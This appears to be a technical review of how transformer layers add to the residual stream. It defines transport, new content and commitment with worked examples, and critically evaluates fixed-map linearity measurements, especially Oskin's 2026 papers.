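# What each transformer layer adds to the residual stream: carrying information, writing content and committing to an output

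## How each layer adds to the residual stream

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It processes the text through a fixed sequence of layers, about a dozen in a small model and around a hundred in a large one. Between layers, the model keeps a list of numbers, called a vector, for each position in the text. Each layer changes that vector only by adding another vector to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) named this running total the residual stream.

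Each layer adds a vector to the residual stream, so anyone with a copy of the model can record exactly what each layer added on a given text. Interpreting these vectors is harder, because a vector might repeat information already in the stream, add new information, or raise the score of a particular next word. Telling these apart takes some knowledge of how a layer computes its vector and how the model turns the final sum into a prediction.

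### From text to vectors

The model operates on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words that a tokenizer cuts from the text. The University of Washington's *Tokenization* slides describe byte-pair encoding, a common way to build the vocabulary, or list of tokens. It starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a body of text, merges that pair into a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches the desired size. The vocabulary of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that researchers still use heavily, has 50,257 tokens.

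Each token in the vocabulary has its own learned vector of $d$ numbers, the embedding. In the simplest arrangement described in *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), the model adds a second learned vector that depends only on the token's position, so the same word starts from different vectors in third and tenth place. The sum is the initial state, $h_0$. The width $d$ was 512 in the original 2017 transformer and is 768 in the GPT-2-sized models trained in *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026). It can reach the tens of thousands in large models.

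A single coordinate of this vector doesn't have to mean anything. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that interacts with it, would not change the model's behavior. However, *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that individual coordinates do have special significance in trained models, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, a standard training algorithm that scales its adjustments separately for each coordinate. Analysts still mostly look for information in directions, meaning fixed combinations of all $d$ coordinates.

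### What one layer does

A layer consists of two sublayers, attention and then a feed-forward network (also called an MLP). In the usual modern design, the pre-normalization decoder, the two update equations at one position are

$$h'_l = h_{l-1} + a_l, \qquad a_l = \mathrm{Attn}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h_{l-1}))$$

$$h_l = h'_l + m_l, \qquad m_l = \mathrm{FFN}_l(\mathrm{Norm}(h'_l))$$

Here $h_{l-1}$ is the state entering layer $l$ and $h_l$ is the state leaving it. Attention also uses the normalized states of earlier positions, which the notation leaves out.

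Norm puts the vector on a standard scale. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the $d$ coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain and adds a learned offset. Most recent models use a simpler variant, RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean and divides by the root mean square instead. Both remove the overall length of the state, so doubling every coordinate gives the sublayer the same input.

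Attention computes a query, a key and a value vector from each normalized state. To update one position, it takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of every position up to and including it, and turns these scores into weights that sum to one. It then takes the weighted sum of the values and multiplies it by an output matrix. Several attention heads do this in parallel, and the layer sums their outputs.

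The feed-forward network multiplies its input by a matrix to get a longer list (3,072 numbers in a GPT-2-sized model), applies a nonlinear function to each number, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to length $d$. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) treats this as 3,072 separate units. Each unit has one fixed column of $d$ numbers, and the input determines only how much of that column the unit adds.

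The layer update is the total that both sublayers add at one position:

$$u_l = h_l - h_{l-1} = a_l + m_l$$

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, use the same quantity under the name "contribution". Substituting each layer's equation into the next gives the final state of a model with $L$ layers:

$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} u_l$$

In a 12-layer model, the final state is the sum of 13 vectors, or 25 counting sublayers separately. The sum is exact as long as the model normalizes only the copy of the stream that each sublayer takes as input. The original 2017 transformer instead normalized the stream itself after each sublayer, which rescaled everything earlier layers had added.

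A layer can cancel something already in the residual stream by adding its negative, so *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) goes too far in describing this additive structure as ensuring that information survives and accumulates across depth. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such cancellation in some feed-forward units, which add a vector nearly opposite to the one they respond to. This may clear space for later use. Space is plausibly short, because by their count, at layer 25 of a 50-layer model, the earlier layers contain about 100 times as many feed-forward units as the stream has dimensions.

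Some models do not follow the two equations. In the Pythia family, attention and the feed-forward network both work from the state that enters the layer, so the feed-forward network does not receive what attention has just added. The sum still holds, but Oskin left those models out because the analysis assumes the sequential order. Newer designs change the sum, and *Depth Memory* (González-Martínez, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) reviews two of them. Attention residuals give each layer a weighted average of all earlier outputs, with different weights at each layer. Hyper-connections keep several parallel streams and mix them at every step. The Kimi and DeepSeek teams have both published work that uses such alternatives at scale, so results about the plain sum may not apply to every current model.

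### From the final state to a prediction

After the last layer the model normalizes the state once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row of $d$ numbers for each token in the vocabulary. The score of token $t$, its logit, is the dot product of row $w_t$ with the normalized final state:

$$z_t = w_t \cdot \mathrm{Norm}(h_L)$$

The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Many models use the same matrix for embedding and unembedding.

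Each row of this matrix is the output direction for one token. Adding a vector that points along a token's row raises that token's logit, though whether it becomes the top prediction depends on the other logits too. A vector at right angles to all the rows would have no direct effect on the prediction, and Oskin describes intermediate content that lies off these directions as invisible to the unembedding. Being off the output directions is best treated as a matter of degree, because with 50,257 rows in a 768-dimensional space, there may be no direction at right angles to every row. Elhage and colleagues found that embeddings and unembeddings concentrate in a fairly small fraction of the dimensions, so a vector can still lie mostly outside the region that affects the logits.

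The sum over layers carries through to the logits, with one condition. Under RMSNorm the final normalization divides by a single number $\rho$, the root mean square of $h_L$, and multiplies by the gains $\gamma$. Writing $u_0$ for the embedding $h_0$,

$$z_t = \frac{1}{\rho} \sum_{l=0}^{L} (\gamma \odot w_t) \cdot u_l$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate. *Diversity of Transformer Layers* (2025) rewrites the logits in this way, and Oskin carries the split down to single units; the general method goes by the name of direct logit attribution. The condition is that $\rho$ stays fixed. It depends on all the updates together, so the split is exact for the run that produced it and would be wrong for a run with one of the updates missing.

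### An exact sum is not a linear function

The final state of the residual stream is a sum of updates, but it is not necessarily a linear function of what earlier layers did. Changing one update by some amount may change the final state by a different amount. Elhage and colleagues' statement that the residual stream has "a deeply linear structure" has caused some confusion about this.

A made-up model whose state is a single number shows how the amount a layer adds can differ from the effect of removing it. The state starts at 1. Layer 1 adds 2, which gives 3. Layer 2 adds the square of whatever it receives, which is 9, so the final state is exactly 1 + 2 + 9, or 12. Without layer 1, layer 2 receives 1 and adds 1, so the final state is 2. Removing layer 1 lowers the final state by 10, even though layer 1 added only 2, because layer 2 then adds 8 less.

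Hewitt's *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* argues that the stream in real transformers is not linear in a useful sense. If a researcher adds a vector $v$ to the state after some layer, every later sublayer receives a different input and produces a different update, so the final state does not shift by $v$ or by a simple function of $v$. Most of this nonlinearity comes from normalization and the nonlinear function in the feed-forward network, and attention, which also draws on other positions, adds to it. Elhage and colleagues had set normalization aside on the grounds that one can merge it into neighbouring weights "up to a variable scaling", but a scaling that varies with the state is itself nonlinear.

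Hewitt goes further, arguing that a network with no residual connections also satisfies a sum of this kind, with weight one on the last layer's output and weight zero on all the others, so the existence of a sum cannot by itself justify any method of interpretation. This is logically correct, though it understates a practical difference. In a transformer every update has weight one, so each has a direct path to the unembedding that one can compute. But each update also affects the output indirectly, through the later layers, and the sum credits these indirect effects to those layers.

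The list of updates therefore shows what each layer added, but not each layer's causal effect. Finding out what the model would have done without a layer requires removing that layer and running the model again.

*Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measures how tightly layers depend on one another in trained models. It uses the Jacobian, the matrix that describes how a small change in the state entering a block changes the state leaving it, and splits that matrix into the identity (the change passing straight through) plus the block's own response. The strongest directions of neighbouring blocks line up about as well as chance would predict, except in the middle of the trained OLMo model, where alignment peaks at 3.8 times the baseline. This suggests fairly loose coupling, but only for small changes and adjacent blocks, so it gives little reason to think that removing a whole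 layer would leave the rest undisturbed.

### Depth and position

One can picture the computation as a grid, with the text running from left to right and the layers from bottom to top. The residual stream at one position is a column. Normalization and the feed-forward network operate within a single column. Only attention moves information between columns, and in these models it does so only from earlier positions to later ones.

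Jurafsky and Martin give the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired." At the token "it", an attention head may bring in information from the column above "chicken". The incoming state at "it" did not contain this information, although the earlier column may have contained it for many layers. Any method that compares an update only with the incoming state at the same position will tend to count such information as new, and much of the disagreement about what layers add is about how to treat it.

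### Tools for comparing vectors

Suppose a researcher runs a model over many pages of text and records, at each position, the state $x$ entering some layer and the update $y$ that the layer adds. The researcher can then compare the two with a few standard tools.

Cosine similarity is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, two random vectors are nearly at right angles, so chance alone would also produce a value close to 0.

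The squared length of a vector is the sum of its squared coordinates. When two vectors are at right angles, the squared length of their sum equals the sum of their squared lengths. So when an update is split into parts at right angles to each other, we can give each part as a percentage of the update's squared length, such as 60%. If the parts are not at right angles, the percentages may not add up to 100.

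A least-squares fit finds the matrix $W$ for which the predictions $Wx$ come closest to the recorded updates, in the sense of minimizing the total of $\lVert y - Wx \rVert^2$ over all positions. R-squared measures how good the predictions are:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum \lVert y - Wx \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert y - \bar{y} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the average update. A value of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than guessing the average every time. For a state of width 768, $W$ has 589,824 entries, enough to match a small sample by accident. Careful studies therefore report held-out R-squared, which they compute on positions that played no part in the fit and which can fall below zero.

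A rotation matrix turns vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them. Oskin uses a standard procedure, orthogonal Procrustes, to find the rotation that best maps one set of states onto another (the procedure also allows reflections). Because a rotation cannot stretch or discard a direction, it can never do better than an unrestricted matrix on the data used for the fit.

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rewrite each state as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary vector is a feature, and people can often describe it by looking at the texts in which it is active. The autoencoder is itself a fitted model, so it can miss things or split them in odd ways. Oskin avoids building on it because researchers would then have to understand two models instead of one.

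With these tools, we can measure the length of a single layer's update at a single position, its direction relative to the incoming state, and how much it directly adds to any token's score. None of these measurements is enough on its own to tell whether the layer repeated what was already in the stream, added something new, or moved the state towards the token that the model goes on to predict.

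## What transport, new content and commitment mean

Transport is the part of a layer's update that follows from the incoming state by a fixed rule, and new content is the rest. Commitment is how far the update moves the state towards the token that the model ends up predicting. It is measured separately for every part of the update, because a layer can commit to a token using content it has just computed or content that was already in the stream.

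### The two cuts

To make the first cut, a researcher uses a least-squares fit to find one matrix $A_l$ per layer that predicts the state leaving the layer, $h_l$, from the state entering it, $h_{l-1}$. This matrix is the fixed map, and it stays the same for every position and every text. Subtracting the incoming state from the map's prediction gives the predicted update, which is the transport:

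$$\tau_l = A_l h_{l-1} - h_{l-1}$$

The rest of the update is new content:

$$n_l = u_l - \tau_l = h_l - A_l h_{l-1}$$

Oskin calls transport "carriage" and describes it as the same transformation applied to whatever is in the state. The term is meant to describe a layer re-expressing information the state already held. The fixed map only estimates this, and in several of the hard cases below, the estimate differs from what the term is meant to describe.

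The second cut uses the output directions. Let $t$ be the token that the model goes on to predict at this position, and let $g$ be the vector of length one that points along $\gamma \odot (w_t - \bar{w})$, where $\bar{w}$ is the average row of the unembedding matrix. Subtracting the average makes sense because raising every logit by the same amount leaves the probabilities unchanged. The part of the update along this direction is

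$$c_l = (g \cdot u_l)\, g$$

If $g \cdot u_l$ is positive, this part is commitment. If it is negative, the layer has moved the state away from the token.

This definition uses a single output direction because counting movement along any token's output direction might exclude nothing, since there may be no direction at right angles to all of them. In *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, Oskin instead passes each sublayer's output through the final normalization and the unembedding, and measures the angle between the resulting logits and the model's final logits. An angle near 90° means that the output has little to do with the final prediction. This method compares the logits of all tokens, while $g$ isolates the winning token. Both methods require the final prediction, so they can measure commitment only after the run has finished.

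The two cuts cross, which gives four kinds of part:

| | Off the output direction | Along the output direction |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted by the fixed map | Old content in changed coordinates | Transported commitment |
| Not predicted by the fixed map | New content with no direct effect on the token's score | New commitment |

A three-way split is often more convenient. It combines both kinds of commitment and uses "transport" and "new content" only for the parts that are not along the output direction.

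### Why a layer would transport anything

The skip connection adds the incoming state to the layer's output, so the next layer would still receive that state unchanged if the layer added nothing. The definition reflects this, since the fixed map is the identity and $\tau_l$ is zero when content stays where it is. It therefore seems odd that a layer would use part of its update on information that would have arrived anyway.

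The directions a model uses to represent content probably turn with depth. If a model represents a feature along one direction at layer 5 and another at layer 6, the skip connection delivers the feature along the old direction, so layer 5 has to subtract the old version and add the new one. Turning a vector by an angle $\theta$ means adding a vector $2\sin(\theta/2)$ times as long. Oskin found that concept directions in GPT-2-sized models turn by about 29° per layer. If the entire state turned by that much, each layer would have to add a vector about half as long as the state to keep the content the same.

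Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) gave an early version of this answer in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that finds features shared between layers and allows each feature a different direction at each layer. In an 18-layer model, most features' directions were much more stable across layers than chance would predict, but they still changed substantially, even across layers where the feature stayed strong. A second crosscoder compared the state entering a feed-forward network with what that network added. Many features appeared in both places, but their two directions were only weakly related. The researchers suggested that feed-forward networks relay many features "without nonlinear modification, but along a different axis". They described the work as preliminary.

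Later measurements in other models also show large drift. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, built directions that make a model more or less inclined to take risks, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The absolute cosine between versions of the same direction at different layers was about 0.5 when the layers were two apart and close to chance when they were eight apart. One direction drifted more slowly, staying at 0.4 to 0.5 even 14 to 16 layers away. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, compared 17 concepts in 29 models at the start and end of the range of layers in which each concept takes shape. The average cosine was 0.285, whereas estimation noise alone would have given 0.970.

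These two results are weaker evidence for transport than they look. Both studies estimate a direction separately at each layer, so the "rotation" is a difference between independent estimates, as Henry acknowledges. A layer that left the old content unchanged and added a large amount of new content about the same concept could produce similar numbers.

Oskin has a better test. It fits one rotation per layer to about 250,000 ordinary states, without using the concepts, and then checks whether this rotation carries the concept directions from one layer to the next. The rotation predicts the next layer's directions with an R-squared of 0.93, compared with 0.76 when the directions are assumed not to move, so it removes about 70% of the error left by that assumption. A rotation fitted on one set of texts works almost as well on others. This is good evidence for a shared rotation, though only in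 12-layer models with about 125 million parameters.

The coordinates may turn simply because nothing prevents it. If $W$ is the matrix that best predicts a layer's update from its input, a symmetric $W$ would stretch the concept directions without turning them. The turn comes from the antisymmetric part of $W$, whose share Oskin measured at 0.675 to 0.687, close to the 0.706 of a random matrix. A layer learns its input and output matrices separately, so there is no reason for their product to be symmetric. The layer's nonlinearity also affects which way the coordinates turn.

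In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin reports that when a researcher adds a vector to the stream, the layers between the bottom and the top carry it in the coordinates in which it was added. This seems to conflict with the findings above, but the two may be compatible. The same model uses only about a quarter of the stream's width, so a vector in a random direction lies mostly outside the part that later layers respond to. The fixed map also summarizes how ordinary states change, which is different from how a layer responds to a disturbance. Oskin found a cosine of only 0.44 between the matrix that best predicts a layer's update and the matrix of the layer's average response to small changes in its input, so a fixed map that fits ordinary states well may not predict what happens to an added vector.

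### A worked example

Take a stream with three dimensions and a state of (5, 0, 1). The third axis is the output direction of the token that the model will predict. Suppose a researcher has fitted the layer's fixed map and found that it turns the first two axes by about 37° and leaves the third alone:

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & -0.6 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The map predicts a next state of (4, 3, 1). The actual next state is (7, 4, 3), so the layer's update is (2, 4, 2).

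The transport is the predicted state minus the incoming one, (−1, 3, 0). It subtracts 1 from the first coordinate and adds 3 to the second, which rotates the content but keeps its length at 5. The map did not predict the rest of the update, (3, 1, 2). This consists of new content perpendicular to the output direction, (3, 1, 0), and commitment along it, (0, 0, 2). All of the commitment here is new because the map leaves the third coordinate at 1. That 1 came through the skip connection and is not part of the update.

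The squared lengths of transport, new content and commitment are 10, 10 and 4. The three parts are at right angles, so these add up to 24, the squared length of the whole update. By squared length, transport makes up 42% of the update, new content 42% and commitment 17%.

These are percentages of the update, not of the state, and the difference matters. The next state has a squared length of 74 and the map's error has a squared length of 14, so the map could be said to account for 81% of the whole state. But assuming that the layer does nothing already accounts for 68%, because most of the next state comes through the skip connection.

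### Squared shares, square roots and overlapping parts

Some researchers report the square root of the squared share. In the example, the square root of 10/24 is 0.65, so transport goes from 42% to 65% for the same vectors. Square-root shares also do not sum to 100%, even when the parts are at right angles, and here they are 65%, 65% and 41%. Oskin reports transport on this scale, so the headline figure of about three quarters of an update corresponds to about 55% by squared length.

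Another problem is that the squared lengths of the parts may not add up to that of the update when the parts are not at right angles. If the actual next state is (8, 6, 3) and everything else stays the same, the update becomes (3, 6, 2), with a squared length of 49. The transport is still (−1, 3, 0) and the commitment is still (0, 0, 2), but the new content is now (4, 3, 0). Their squared lengths are 10, 4 and 25, which add up to only 39, or about 80% of the update's squared length. The missing 10 comes from the overlap between the transport and the new content, which point partly in the same direction.

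They can also cancel. If the next state is (6, 1, 3), the update is (1, 1, 2), with a squared length of 6. The transport alone still has a squared length of 10, so by a simple ratio, transport would make up 167% of the update.

Oskin avoids impossible figures of this kind by measuring only the part of the update that lies along the predicted one. Writing $p$ for positions that played no part in the fit, the share is

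$$s = \left( \frac{\sum_p \left( u_p \cdot \tau_p / \lVert \tau_p \rVert \right)^2}{\sum_p \lVert u_p \rVert^2} \right)^{1/2}$$

which cannot exceed one. In the three versions of the example, the transport vector is identical but the measures disagree widely:

| Update | Squared length of transport ÷ squared length of update | Squared share along the prediction | Square root of that share |
|---|---|---|---|
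| (2, 4, 2) | 42% | 42% | 65% |
| (3, 6, 2) | 20% | 46% | 68% |
| (1, 1, 2) | 167% | 7% | 26% |

The formula squares the dot product, so an update pointing exactly opposite to the prediction would get a perfect score. It also ignores whether the prediction has the right length. Held-out R-squared penalizes both mistakes, so it is worth computing as well.

With an unrestricted least-squares fit, the overlaps between $\tau$ and $n$ sum to zero over the positions used for the fit, so the squared shares of $\tau$ and $n$ add to 100% in total over those positions. This need not hold at any single position, on new text, or for a map restricted to a rotation.

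### Hard cases

In the sentence about the tired chicken, whatever attention brings from "chicken" to "it" counts as new content, because the fixed map uses only the incoming state at "it". "New" therefore means new to this position, whether or not the model had already computed it elsewhere. A map that also used the state at "chicken" might well classify the same vector as transport, since attention only normalizes that state, multiplies it by fixed matrices and weights the result.

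Szablewski and Masiak (2025), in *Activation Transport Operators*, draw a similar distinction between features "linearly transported" from an earlier layer and features that later layers have "synthesised". They map each position only to itself, which they list as a limitation because it may miss information that attention brings from other positions. Copied information can also be counted as transported. If the state at "it" already makes "chicken" likely, the fixed map will predict part of what attention delivers.

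A computed result counts as transport if it is a linear function of the state. Suppose the state holds a price on one axis and a tax on another, and a layer writes their sum on a third. The fixed map predicts the sum perfectly, so it counts as transport, even though most people would call this a computation. Szablewski and Masiak acknowledge that their maps cannot separate transported features from linear combinations of earlier ones, and therefore underestimate how much the layers synthesize.

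The problem also affects nonlinear results. Suppose two features are each present half the time, independently, and a layer computes whether both are present. No linear map can do this exactly, but the best linear guess, half of the first plus half of the second minus a quarter, has an R-squared of two thirds. Most of the variation in the result of a logical operation would then count as transport. If the two features always occurred together in the researcher's texts, all of the variation would count as transport.

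What counts as new also depends on how flexible the map is. To separate changes of coordinates from updates that matter to the output, Yoo (2026), in *On the Geometric Structure of Layer Updates in Deep Language Models*, fits a different map around each state, using the 64 most similar states. These local maps can reproduce much more of what a layer does than one fixed matrix can, so less is left over. Yoo accepts that the leftover depends on the chosen class of maps, and that it may come from other positions or from nonlinear processing at the same position. When the local maps replaced the real layer, larger errors in the state went with larger changes in the output, with a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.91 in four Pythia models but only 0.32 in DistilGPT2. Some correlation is almost guaranteed, because a less accurate state usually gives a less accurate output, so this is modest evidence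 that the unpredicted part contains the updates that matter to the output.

**Erasure of old content.** Suppose a layer always clears the first axis, turning (5, 0, 1) into (0, 0, 1). The fixed map predicts the update of (−5, 0, 0) exactly, so all of it counts as transport, even though the content is gone. This is probably the worst mismatch between the formula and the idea of transport as re-expressing information. Restricting the map to a rotation helps, because a rotation cannot shrink anything to zero. It also helps to check whether the content now appears elsewhere. Oskin describes the bottom two layers of one model as erasing the input token and storing it off the token axis, which moves the content rather than losing it. If a layer clears an axis only in some contexts, the fixed map will miss much of the change, and the remainder will count as new content although the layer has only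 removed something.

**Pure rescaling** happens when a layer adds a multiple of the incoming state, which changes the state's length but not its direction. If the multiple is the same at every position, the fixed map predicts the update, so it counts as transport. If the multiple varies, the map captures roughly the average and the rest counts as new content, even though the state's direction hasn't changed. Rescaling still affects what later layers do, because an update of a given size turns a longer state by less.

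In *Disentangling Representation Evolution in Transformers through Directional Decomposition*, He, Zhang and Yan (2026) split each update into a part parallel to the incoming state and a part perpendicular to it. They found substantial parallel parts in every model they examined, which is surprising because the skip connection already preserves the state's direction. In Qwen3-1.7B, removing the perpendicular part raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by tens of thousands of points for the attention outputs and by millions for the feed-forward outputs. Changes to the parallel part did much less damage, though performance fell quickly when they multiplied the parallel part of the feed-forward outputs by a factor outside the range from 0 to 1.

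This result does little to distinguish transport from new content, because the perpendicular part contains both. In the worked example, about 90% of the transport, measured by squared length, is perpendicular to the incoming state.

Changes in length also complicate the second cut. Oskin cites work by Stolfo and colleagues on "entropy neurons", feed-forward units that add vectors almost entirely outside the region the unembedding responds to. These vectors change the length of the state, which changes the model's confidence after the final normalization. The units therefore change the output probabilities, even though they contribute almost no commitment by the definition above.

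**An answer computed early and converted late.** Suppose that halfway through the network the state is (5, 0, 0), and the first axis already encodes the right answer in a form that the unembedding does not respond to. Near the end, a layer changes the state to (4, 0, 3), an update of (−1, 0, 3). If the layer applies the same rotation everywhere, all of the update is transport, and 90% of it by squared length is also commitment. This is transported commitment, and a method based only on when the answer becomes decodable would date it to the late layer.

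A layer that worked out the answer from scratch could leave exactly the same state as one that moved an answer already in the stream. Oskin points out that no decoder of the state can distinguish these two cases, and instead tests whether a rotation of the earlier states accounts for the later ones. The test is informative, but a layer could also copy the answer without rotating anything, for example by taking (5, 0, 0) to (5, 0, 3). An unrestricted fixed map would predict this copy perfectly, while no rotation could, because the state has become longer. Evidence that a layer added the answer instead of rotating it into place therefore doesn't show whether the answer was already in the stream.

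## How much of a layer's update a fixed map predicts

In the models studied most closely, a fixed map predicts a little over half of a layer's update, measured by squared length. Mark Oskin, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, reports the square root of this fraction, 74%, and concludes that most of what a layer adds is transport. The measurement looks sound for the small models it covers. The conclusion is harder to accept, because a fixed map can predict things other than transport and Oskin omits an obvious comparison when reporting the main causal test.

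### Predicting the state and predicting the update

The idea that transformer layers are nearly linear is older than Oskin's work. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2024), in *Your Transformer is Secretly Linear*, fitted one matrix per layer in GPT, LLaMA, OPT, BLOOM and other models to predict the state leaving the layer from the state entering it. They put the entering states into a matrix $X$ and the leaving states into a matrix $Y$, with one row per position, subtracted the averages, and scaled each matrix so that its squared entries summed to one. Their linearity score was

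$$1 - \min_A \lVert \tilde{X}A - \tilde{Y} \rVert^2$$

where the tildes mark the scaled matrices. This is R-squared for the whole state, computed on the same positions as the fit. It came out close to 1 in every model they tried, with a headline value of 0.99.

The skip connection accounts for much of that number. Suppose a layer adds a vector that is a tenth as long as the state and unrelated to it. The fixed map then predicts none of the update, but it still predicts the part carried by the skip connection, so R-squared for the next state is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. A layer can therefore have a linearity score of 0.99 even when no fixed map can predict any of its update.

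Razzhigaev and colleagues noticed this problem. They found that each block's contribution is small in norm compared with the stream, and when they subtracted the incoming state and scored only the update, linearity fell significantly in their plots. The paper's title therefore overstates its results. Later work has kept both versions of the score. *MLLM-Microscope* (2026), for example, applies them to models that process images as well as text.

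The lower score also depends on training. When Razzhigaev and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on four tasks each, the linearity of the update rose in all 28 cases, by 0.004 to 0.38. *How Linear Is a Transformer Feed-Forward Block?* (2026) avoids the skip connection by fitting the best linear map from a single feed-forward network's input to its output. In some cases, one matrix with an eighth of the parameters can replace the network almost without loss, and the paper concludes that this linearity is learned and doesn't come from the architecture. So we shouldn't expect the predictable share of the update to be the same in all transformers.

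### Oskin's models

Oskin trained models from scratch so that several runs would differ only in their random seed. Each model has the GPT-2 small design, with 12 layers, a stream of width 768 and about 125 million parameters. Each was trained on one pass through OpenWebText, a collection of web pages with about 8.9 billion tokens. *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, from August 2026, reports nine runs, of which five produced a usable model. *Through the Looking Glass*, from September, lists eight runs, also with five usable.

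The five usable models have the same average perplexity and the same perplexity range in both papers, so they are almost certainly the same models. The September measurement uses a different method from the August one, but the author and very likely the models are the same, so it is a less independent check than Oskin presents it as.

The usable runs reached perplexities of 19.0 to 19.7, while the three that the September paper excludes ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. Oskin chose the cutoff on quality alone, before computing any measure of interpretability. This was sensible because the failed runs had lost much of the variety in their states. Their early layers used 30 to 46 directions by a standard count of effective dimensions, compared with 98 to 107 in the good runs. States with less variety are easier to predict, so including the failed runs might have inflated the apparent amount of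 transport. Every failed run also scored better than every good one on a different measure, how well a unit's weights identify the tokens that activate it.

A failure rate of four in nine is high. Oskin cites an earlier measurement in which about one in ten runs of the same model on the same data diverged early in training. He attributes the higher rate to the lack of stabilizing techniques and a policy of never repairing a run by hand. The surviving models perform normally for their size, so the failures are probably a small worry for the results below.

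Oskin also trained variants, including one that the September paper calls the sigmoid model. It replaces GELU, the usual nonlinear function in the feed-forward units, with the logistic function, whose output is always between 0 and 1. Its attention heads also squash their values into that range, and its training included a small extra term that pushed activations towards 0 or 1. Its quality is about the same as the baseline's, but because the model combines three changes, any difference in transport between the two has more than one possible cause.

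### From a fitted matrix to a percentage

For each layer, Oskin records the state $x$ entering the layer and the state $x'$ leaving it at a sample of positions $P$, and finds the matrix that minimizes

$$\sum_{p \in P} \lVert x'_p - A x_p \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert A \rVert^2$$

The added term, called a ridge penalty, discourages large entries. It keeps the solution stable when some directions of the stream hardly vary, since the data alone would then say little about how to treat them. The minimum has a closed form:

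$$A = \Big( \sum_p x'_p x_p^{\top} \Big) \Big( \sum_p x_p x_p^{\top} + \lambda I \Big)^{-1}$$

The predicted update at a new position is $\tau = Ax - x$. Oskin compares it with the actual update $u$ on a second sample of positions that has no overlap with the first, using the projection score from the worked example earlier. That score is easier to interpret when written with $\theta_p$, the angle between the predicted and the actual update at position $p$:

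$$s^2 = \frac{\sum_p \lVert u_p \rVert^2 \cos^2 \theta_p}{\sum_p \lVert u_p \rVert^2}$$

So the squared score is an average of the squared cosines between the predicted and actual updates, with more weight on positions with long updates. At width 768, a prediction in a random direction would give $s$ of about 4%. A score of 74% corresponds to a typical angle of about 42°.

Oskin repeats the fit with a rotation to find out how much of this a pure change of coordinates can account for. Orthogonal Procrustes factors the matrix $\sum_p x'_p x_p^{\top}$ by singular value decomposition into $U D V^{\top}$, where $U$ and $V$ preserve lengths and angles and $D$ only stretches. Dropping $D$ gives the best rotation, $Q = UV^{\top}$. Oskin scores $Qx - x$ in the same way and calls the difference, $s(A) - s(Q)$, the shear. It includes everything the full map can do beyond a rotation.

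These are the results, as medians over layers, with the squared shares added:

| | Baseline | Sigmoid model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed map, score | 74% | 79% |
| Fixed map, share of squared length | 55% | 62% |
| Rotation only, score | 63% | 66% |
| Rotation only, share of squared length | 40% | 44% |
| Shear in the first layer, points of score | 35 | 50 |
| Shear in the other layers, points of score | 11 | 11 |

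The square-root scale makes transport look more dominant than it is. In the baseline, the part of the update that lies along the prediction has 55% of the squared length and the rest has 45%. Oskin's scale takes the square root of these shares, which raises the rest to 67%. That figure doesn't show that a layer mostly adds new content, because the scale inflates both parts.

The score ignores the length of the prediction, so held-out R-squared is a useful check. Oskin reports that it is positive at every depth. This rules out the worst cases, but a positive value could mean the map explains 5% of the variation or 50%, so the actual values would be more useful.

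Another weakness is that the denominator is the total squared length of the updates, whereas R-squared uses their variation around the average. If a layer added the same vector at every position, that vector would therefore raise the layer's score, provided the map could produce it, which it probably can. Oskin shows elsewhere in the paper that the inputs to these layers contain a direction whose value is nearly the same at every position, and uses it as a substitute for the constant terms that the models lack. The map could use a similar direction in the stream to write a constant vector. Such a vector carries no information about the text, so it is neither transported nor new content, but it would count as transport here. The size of this effect is unknown, but subtracting the average update before scoring would show it.

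The weighting by squared length could matter as well. Razzhigaev and colleagues found that in some layers of OPT-1.3B, the errors of the linear fit have a long tail, with a few tokens where the layer is far from linear. They suggest that these rare cases may strongly influence the model's behavior. Averaging over positions and then taking the median over layers cannot show such cases.

### The first layer

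The shear is three to five times larger in the first layer than in the later ones. The first layer's input is the raw sum of a token's embedding and its position vector, so its function differs from theirs. Oskin finds that the best rotation between the states before and after the first layer is 81°, compared with 10° to 18° for later layers.

A high fixed-map score would be hard to interpret as transport in this layer, because a map that strongly shrinks some directions discards some of the information in them, or at least makes it harder for later layers to use. The small shear in the other layers is better evidence of transport, since a rotation could also predict most of what the map predicts there.

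Shear is a difference between two square roots, so it isn't a share of any quantity. At the baseline medians, the full map exceeds the rotation by 11 points in score but by 15 points in squared length.

### The argument that most of an update is transport

Oskin reasons that if a layer only transports information, re-expressing what is in the state, it applies the same transformation whatever the state contains, so a fixed map can predict the result. Oskin's conclusion also requires the converse, that whatever a fixed map predicts is re-expression. This is false because a fixed map can also predict a constant vector, and in the hard cases described earlier it predicted sums, deletions and part of what attention brings from other positions.

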